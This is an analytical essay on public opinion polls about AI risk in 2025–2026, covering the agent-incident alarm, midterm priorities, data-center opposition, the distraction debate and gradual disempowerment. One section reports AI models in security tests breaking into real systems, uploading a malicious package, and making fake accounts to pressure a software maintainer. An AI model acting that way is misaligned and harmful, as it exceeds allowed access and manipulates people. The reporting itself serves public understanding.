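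Gallup asks this question only of people with jobs, and its 2023 sample included 491 of them. If the last two samples were about that size, chance could easily produce a change of three points but seldom one above five. The seven-point rise since 2025 is therefore probably real, though the true rise may have been smaller or larger. The doubling since 2017 is far too large to be chance. The question doesn't mention AI, so some workers may have been thinking of other machines.

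In the most quoted poll result of the autumn, 64% of adults surveyed thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. It published no earlier answers to the same question alongside the result, so the 64% figure alone cannot show a trend.

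Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February, and *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%. Pew allowed people to say they were not sure, and 16% did. In the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone chose one of the three speeds, 27% said the pace was about right, compared with 19% in Pew's. Many people with no firm view seem to choose "about right" when they have to pick a speed, so offering a "not sure" option can change the other figures even if nobody has changed their mind. Results from the same pollster can also vary over a short period. An Economist/YouGov poll in mid-May found 71% saying AI was moving too fast, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported, and another found 65% about two weeks later, according to YouGov (2026). Those two polls on their own could be mistaken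 for evidence of a sharp fall in concern.

### Other countries

All of these poll series are American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In September 2026 Gallup published a survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern, although people in Western countries were very worried (Diego-Rosell (2026), *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In YouGov's comparison of nine Western countries, the English-speaking ones were consistently more negative about AI than the others.

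Pew Research Center's international survey, which found more concern than excitement about AI, seems to contradict Gallup's. Across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally both, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. The two organisations polled different sets of countries and asked different questions, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

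Brazilians' views of AI look different depending on the poll question. Pew found Brazilians about as concerned as Americans about AI in daily life. But in a poll that asked whether AI would make society better or worse, Brazil was among the most positive countries, along with Nigeria, Vietnam and India (GZERO Media, 2026). Someone can expect a technology to help the country grow and still feel uneasy about having it at home. Gallup is checking whether its AI questions mean the same thing in different countries, and whether people who have never used AI can give meaningful answers (Gallup).

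The rise in concern since 2021 may therefore be partly specific to the United States. None of these surveys has tracked opinion in Nigeria or India for a similar period, so they cannot show whether optimism there is growing or fading.

### The alarm over AI agents in autumn 2026

Yearly polls are too infrequent to capture a single burst of alarm. The clearest recent burst was about AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

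On 30 July 2026 Anthropic began disclosing cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. By 9 September it had disclosed four. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

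The alarm soon reached national politics. The danger that AI could escape human control, once "the stuff of science fiction" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), had become a more pressing concern. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed this, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

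The disclosures came in instalments, which gave reporters several occasions to return to the subject. Half of the media storms that Litterer, Jurgens and Card measured were over within 11 days, but in this case companies were still confirming new cases six weeks after the first. In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its investigation of a separate incident. During a July test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. These dates don't measure how much journalists wrote or how many people read it.

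The public's answers appear to have hardly changed. AP-NORC interviewed people about two weeks after Anthropic's fourth disclosure, and its 64% was almost the same as Pew's and YouGov's figures from February and early June. Majorities already thought AI was moving too fast before they heard of any break-in, so the incidents had less room to raise those numbers. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll also wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but there is no earlier reading to compare, so it is unclear how much of that was new.

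The gap between the parties may have changed more. In YouGov's poll of early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in late September were 76% and 54%. Between the two polls, Trump opposed a slowdown, which could have led some Republicans to change their answer, as people often do when their party's leader takes a side. But the two pollsters asked different questions, and only a repeat of one of the polls could confirm that the gap has widened. If AI becomes a partisan issue, Garland's argument suggests that the alarm will last longer.

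By December a few official responses to the incidents were under way. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents. In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines. Google and Meta, whose models had both broken into companies, did not sign, according to The Next Web. Neither agreement includes penalties, though the FTC inquiry may lead to some.

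Unease also persisted inside AI companies. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The general public had recently had a chance to express its own view in the midterm elections.

### What voters put first

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. In the last week of the campaign, Gallup reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives the same order, with 50% of registered voters calling the economy extremely important and 50% saying the same of health care. Immigration and crime were among the other leading concerns. Pew's October survey also found that the economy ranked first among voters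 of both parties (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

Pew's July survey gives the best view of where AI ranked among voters' priorities, because it didn't offer a list of issues. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked 2,779 registered voters to name the one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress in their district discuss. Economic issues came first with 29%, and about half of those answers were about the cost of living. Government ethics had 9%, immigration 7%, healthcare 5%, and foreign policy and Trump 4% each. AI did not reach 4%. Two weeks earlier, a Pew survey drawn from the same panel had found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI.

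Both results can be true because the questions measure different things. A question about concern covers one subject at a time, so a person can be concerned about AI, crime and the price of eggs all at once. With a question about priorities, people have to choose among those concerns, and the results depend heavily on how many they can choose. EconoTimes' *October Poll Finds Economy and Living Costs Nearly Tied for U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% of 1,119 adults cited the economy in an October poll that allowed more than one answer, almost three times the share who named it when Pew's voters had to pick one issue.

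People's priorities also change faster than their level of concern. Each month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The share naming an economic problem fell from 37% in May to 28% in July, while Pew's measure of concern about AI has moved by no more than two points a year since 2023. People's top priorities depend on petrol prices, wars and other recent events, so an issue can drop down the list while people worry about it as much as before.

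Polls on which issue matters most probably undercount worry about AI. A worker who fears that software will take her job may name the economy, and a man whose electricity bill has gone up because of data centers may name the cost of living.

People also tend to expect the harm to fall on somebody else or to come later, which makes it hard to vote on. In Pew's June survey, 71% thought AI would mean fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, but only 27% of workers told Gallup they feared technology would soon make their own job obsolete.

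Voters didn't see much of a choice between the parties, either. In Pew's July survey, 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure for any of the 12 issues it covered. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Voters who care a great deal about AI may therefore not know which candidate to support, while those who care as much about abortion usually do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

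Senior congressional staffers also did not expect AI to be a top campaign issue. In a spring 2026 survey, 93% of them put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% put AI or data centers there, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). They were probably right about the top three, but they may have underestimated how many voters would have data centers on their minds.

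### Why a data center mobilises people

AI data centers are buildings full of computers that use enormous amounts of electricity. In the exit polls, over half of voters said these data centers were a major factor in their vote, though they were not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities nationally and in every close Senate race opposed having one built in their community.

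Voters who call data centers a major factor may be overstating how much the issue affected their vote, since they can say the same of several issues and naming data centers in the question reminds people of them. The way people voted partly supports this scepticism. Most of those who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so their opposition was generally not strong enough to make them change sides.

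Ohio's Senate race shows why the effect on results is hard to measure. Data centers were an issue in the campaign, and voters who opposed having one in their community backed the winner, the Democrat Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026). Brown also had large leads among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was in bad shape. These groups overlap, and many opponents of data centers would presumably have voted for him anyway, so an exit poll can't show how many voters the issue persuaded.

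Even so, data centers went further as an election issue than any other part of the AI debate in these polls. Money is a large part of the reason. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed one. Support fell to 23% when the question added that the building would raise their energy bill by $5 a month, and to 12% when the increase was $50 a month.

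That poll found much less initial opposition than others did. A separate poll before the election put opposition to an AI data center in one's own community at 72%, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The polls differ in date and wording, so the gap doesn't prove that opinion hardened. The price test is more informative than either headline figure because most poll questions about AI ask people to approve or disapprove without mentioning a cost, and here even a few dollars changed many people's answers.

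A proposed data center is also a more specific target than the general danger of AI, because residents know where it would go and which company wants to build it. Often a local board or council must decide whether to allow it, usually after a public meeting that opponents can attend. Theusch could do nothing about the progress of self-driving trucks, but residents can vote out the officials who approve a data center. Because Republicans and Democrats both tend to object, a candidate from either party can oppose a project without losing many supporters.

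Downs expected public interest to decline when a problem hurts a minority and the arrangement that causes it benefits the majority. A data center hurts a minority of the country, but those people can be a majority in the place that decides whether to allow it, and they already know one another. It can also raise electricity prices for other customers of the same power company, which gives them a reason to oppose it too. The benefits go mostly to companies and users elsewhere.

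Opposition to data centers is not a good measure of alarm about AI. In the Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% the risk of blackouts, and 21% job losses. People who use chatbots every day can still oppose a data center, and those who fear losing control of AI may live hundreds of miles from the nearest site.

Local opposition to data centers may still outlast the alarm over the agents, because a data center takes years to plan and electricity bills arrive every month. But opponents who win have less reason to continue, so residents who block a data center may lose interest, as the campaigners against comic books did.

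## Immediate AI harms compared with extinction and slow systemic risks

A proposed data center is a more definite thing to oppose than extinction by AI, which may never happen. Some critics nevertheless think the threat of extinction holds too much of the public's attention and will lead people to neglect the harm AI is already doing.

### The distraction argument

An arts and humanities scholar made this complaint before ChatGPT's release, in an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholar said that books about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, tell wonderful stories, which makes the subject easy to talk about but doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

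The complaint grew louder after the extinction statement of May 2023. In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, says the editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament, said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. One of that paper's authors has also argued that wealthy countries' talk of extinction draws investment into the digital economy at poorer countries' expense.

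Critics seldom say how the distraction is supposed to work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into a premise, that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype about AI and more investment in it, and a conclusion, that these effects draw effort away from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT's success attracted it, and the resulting boom made more people afraid. Investment also does not have to distract companies from present harms, since those harms can damage their brands.

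Those replies weaken the argument but don't refute it, since fear and investment could reinforce each other. Even if hearing about extinction doesn't make individuals worry less about bias, fake images or lost jobs, governments, foundations and newspapers could still give those harms less money, time and space.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such narratives distract individuals from those harms. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research questions,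 and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

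Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's *capability* (how likely they thought AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem). Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about *likelihood* over the next ten years and *impact* (how significant the outcome would be if it happened). The third experiment used all three measures.

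The table gives the effect of reading about extinction, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The team had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to pass the usual test by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
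|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The alarming headlines raised belief in existential danger by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, ratings of immediate harm also rose, by roughly two-thirds as much. They should have fallen if belief in existential danger crowded out other worries. People who read about one danger from AI may find the others easier to believe.

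The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, the only sign of distraction in the table. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05 and too close to dismiss. The third experiment is the better guide because it was larger and each person rated every statement, whereas earlier participants rated one chosen at random from each category. Based on its published P value, the true effect there probably lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Reading about extinction could therefore still make immediate harms seem very slightly less serious, but probably not by as much as the second experiment indicated.

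In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks, and the University of Zurich titled its press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

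The ratings don't quite support that conclusion. Biased decisions and misinformation are already happening, so almost anyone would rate them as more likely over ten years than a catastrophe. People may still worry more about the less likely harm, as a homeowner may worry more about a fire than a burst pipe. The equal ratings for impact are harder to interpret. Participants probably gave every serious harm a high number, although the ratings taken literally mean they thought losing control of AI would matter about as much as biased decisions.

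### What the experiments leave open

The participants read five headlines once, whereas people who follow the news see such warnings for months. The experiments on repeated wrongdoing suggest that each repetition would affect them a little less. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the last of them responded in June 2024, long before any company disclosed that its AI agents had broken into real systems.

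A rating scale also makes distraction hard to detect, because participants could rate every risk highly, whereas the distraction argument is that limited attention forces people to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

Whether institutions are distracted remains an open question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but lists the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unresolved. It contrasts the study with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms. Testing for distraction in institutions would mean tracking budgets, committee hearings and regulators' caseloads over several years. Evidence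 from 2023 on searches, grants and the agenda of Britain's summit was mixed.

When the study appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, said that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also doubted the institutional version of the argument. He thought campaigners against immediate harms and campaigners against catastrophe had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, despite their reluctance to cooperate. Hoes was more cautious in the press release, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones.

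### Three polls in September 2026

By September 2026 the danger had become less hypothetical. Companies had disclosed the agents' break-ins, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked American AI companies to slow down together. Within about two weeks, three pollsters published surveys on whether AI might harm humanity.

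The London firm Public First ran the first poll, for Politico, questioning 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. That makes 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The majority depends on the 26% who chose "moderate", and "terrified" describes them poorly. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue.

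CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not stop, and they were still hopeful about scientific advances.

In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while a quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

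These are single readings taken during a period of alarm. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. The fear has thus outlasted the burst of coverage in 2023, though we can't tell from two readings whether it dipped in between. The split between liberals and conservatives also fits Garland's suggestion that alarm lasts longer once it belongs to one political side.

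### Separate questions and forced choices

Quinnipiac found that most people fear for human survival, but only a third are most worried about the machines themselves. Both can be true because people can fear something without worrying about it most, just as voters can be concerned about AI and still put the economy first.

The 33% figure counts people who put rogue agents first, so it is a poor measure of how many fear them. If a hundred people each rated human misuse of AI at 9 out of 10 and rogue agents at 8, all hundred would say they were very concerned about agents, but none would pick agents over misuse. The published totals show that at least some people answered this way. Even if everyone who was not concerned about human survival, or gave no answer, had chosen human misuse, they would account for only 27 of its 52 percentage points. At least a quarter of Americans must therefore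 be concerned about human survival but more worried about what people will do with AI than about rogue agents.

Questions about one risk at a time have the opposite weakness. Naming a danger brings it to mind, and people can easily say they are somewhat concerned about it, so answers to several such questions tend to be high and close together. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, about as many adults gave high importance to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. Readers can't tell from those figures which goal people would give up if they had to.

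The Quinnipiac question also doesn't compare immediate harms with extinction. Its first option was AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and people who picked it may have been thinking of a scam or a fake video, or of a catastrophe such as a terrorist's engineered virus. The result is better evidence of whom people blame than of how soon they expect the harm.

The question also changes how many people appear alarmed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (The Argument, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. Depending on the question, the share of alarmed Americans can be 73%, 63%, 27% or 6%. The polls' dates and samples differ far too little to explain that range.

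The Argument's headline treats a low ranking as indifference, which is unfair to people with more urgent problems. Surprisingly, its figures show that voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than everyone else to rank AI among their top two issues, at roughly 7% against 5%. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. Rounding makes the 7% and 5% approximate. Still, people who expected AI to kill everybody would surely rank it above the price of petrol, unless they thought extinction was decades away or that no candidate could prevent it. Some respondents probably said "likely" to express distrust of AI.

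### Why abstract risks may move people less

Psychologists have several explanations for why a danger as large as extinction might leave people fairly calm, all drawn from research on other subjects.

*Psychological distance* is the sense that something is far away in time or place, happens to other kinds of people, or may not happen at all. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) that people think about distant things abstractly and close ones in concrete detail. Extinction by AI is distant in most of these ways. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, gives a similar explanation for its poll results. He says voters see worrying possibilities, but the danger stays theoretical until it affects their own lives. He points out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering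 and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. He also recalls that polls before 2022 gave little indication of how badly ending the constitutional right to abortion would hurt Republicans.

Anne van Valkengoed, Linda Steg and Goda Perlaviciute reviewed research on climate change in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023). They found that most people already see climate change as real and close, and that making it seem closer does not reliably make people do more about it. If the same is true of AI, making the danger seem closer to voters may change what they say about it more than how they vote.

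People's concern may also fail to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, which psychologists call *psychic numbing*. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues described aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. People valued the aid more when the refugees came from a camp of 11,000 than when they came from a camp of 250,000, because saving 41% of a camp feels like a greater success than saving 2%.

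In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference in badness was greater between the first two than between the last two, because they were thinking of the people who would die. More people judged extinction uniquely bad when asked to consider the long-term consequences, including the generations who would never live. Numbing is therefore only part of the explanation, because people can also reason about extinction as if it were just another very large disaster.

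The *identifiable victim effect* is the claim that people will do more for one named person than for many anonymous ones. It is the best-known of these ideas and now the most doubtful. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the effect of Rokia's story.

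Later evidence has been much weaker. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 tests in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.05, which explains a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people help. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reran parts of the Rokia study with 1,004 people and found essentially no difference between hypothetical donations in response to her story and in response to statistics. People may treat imaginary money differently, so the replication does not prove that the original was a fluke. Still, the effect is a weak basis for explaining why the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine led to laws while warnings of extinction have led to few.

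### Slow systemic risks

Films have given people pictures of extinction by AI, with a rebellious machine, a war and a last group of survivors. People have no such familiar picture of some of the harms that worry researchers. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* existential risk, a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken societies until one more shock causes a collapse.

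In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without any AI rebelling. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and companies need them as workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence over institutions, even where they can't vote. If AI comes to do most of the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them. Each step can be cheaper or more convenient than what it replaces, so there may never be a point when anyone has cause to object.

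*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage existing AI systems do can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news would find it harder to contain a pandemic. On this view, a campaign against AI-made falsehoods also helps, to a small extent, to prevent extinction.

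A slow risk is also unlikely to go through Downs's cycle, because no dramatic event starts the stage of alarmed discovery. Leaded petrol was a risk of this kind once the scare over the factory deaths had passed.

In May 2026, 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, according to CBS News (2026). The same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers, and 71% thought they wanted scientific and medical advances. These figures don't show whether people expect the companies to succeed or how much they would mind. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that voters considered large technology companies a bigger threat to the country than the government.

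Polls on control give conflicting results. In the Fox poll, 79% of voters said they controlled technology and 20% said it controlled them. Yet 55% of American adults told Pew in 2024 that they wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives. A person may feel in control of her phone but not of the software a bank uses to judge her loan application. Neither question would detect gradual disempowerment, which could happen to a whole society while nearly everyone in it felt in control of their own devices.

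Survey wording can also combine the two kinds of danger. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) groups several survey statements under loss of human control. One is that AI systems can influence people's opinions and decisions, which is already true of any recommendation feed. Another is that future systems may become harmful in ways humans cannot control. Someone could agree with the first and dismiss the second, so an average of the two would not mean much.

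Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) comes closer, because it measures confidence in AI to act in the public interest and compares it with an earlier result. Overall confidence barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it was 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. If confidence is higher in whichever party is friendlier to the industry, it is an unreliable measure of whether people think they are losing power.

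Direct questions about slow systemic risks seem to be rare in large polls, though nobody appears to have counted them. The September polls led with questions about survival, human control and the pace of development, and Hoes and Gilardi divided their statements into existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Pew has asked the public every year about concern over AI in daily life, but no well-known series has done the same for gradual loss of influence. A pollster could easily ask whether ordinary people will have more or less say over important decisions in twenty years than they do now, and what part AI will play in that.

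People may not mention political and civic harms from AI unless something prompts them. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sorted the harms people named into 17 types. Among people who received no story, worse health, lost services or benefits, and privacy violations made up 79% of the answers. Only people who had discussed a fictional story about the technology named political and civic harms. The researchers measured the variety of answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.3 for people who received no story, 2.9 for those who only read one, and 3.7 for those who also discussed it, equivalent to about five, eight and thirteen equally common types of harm.
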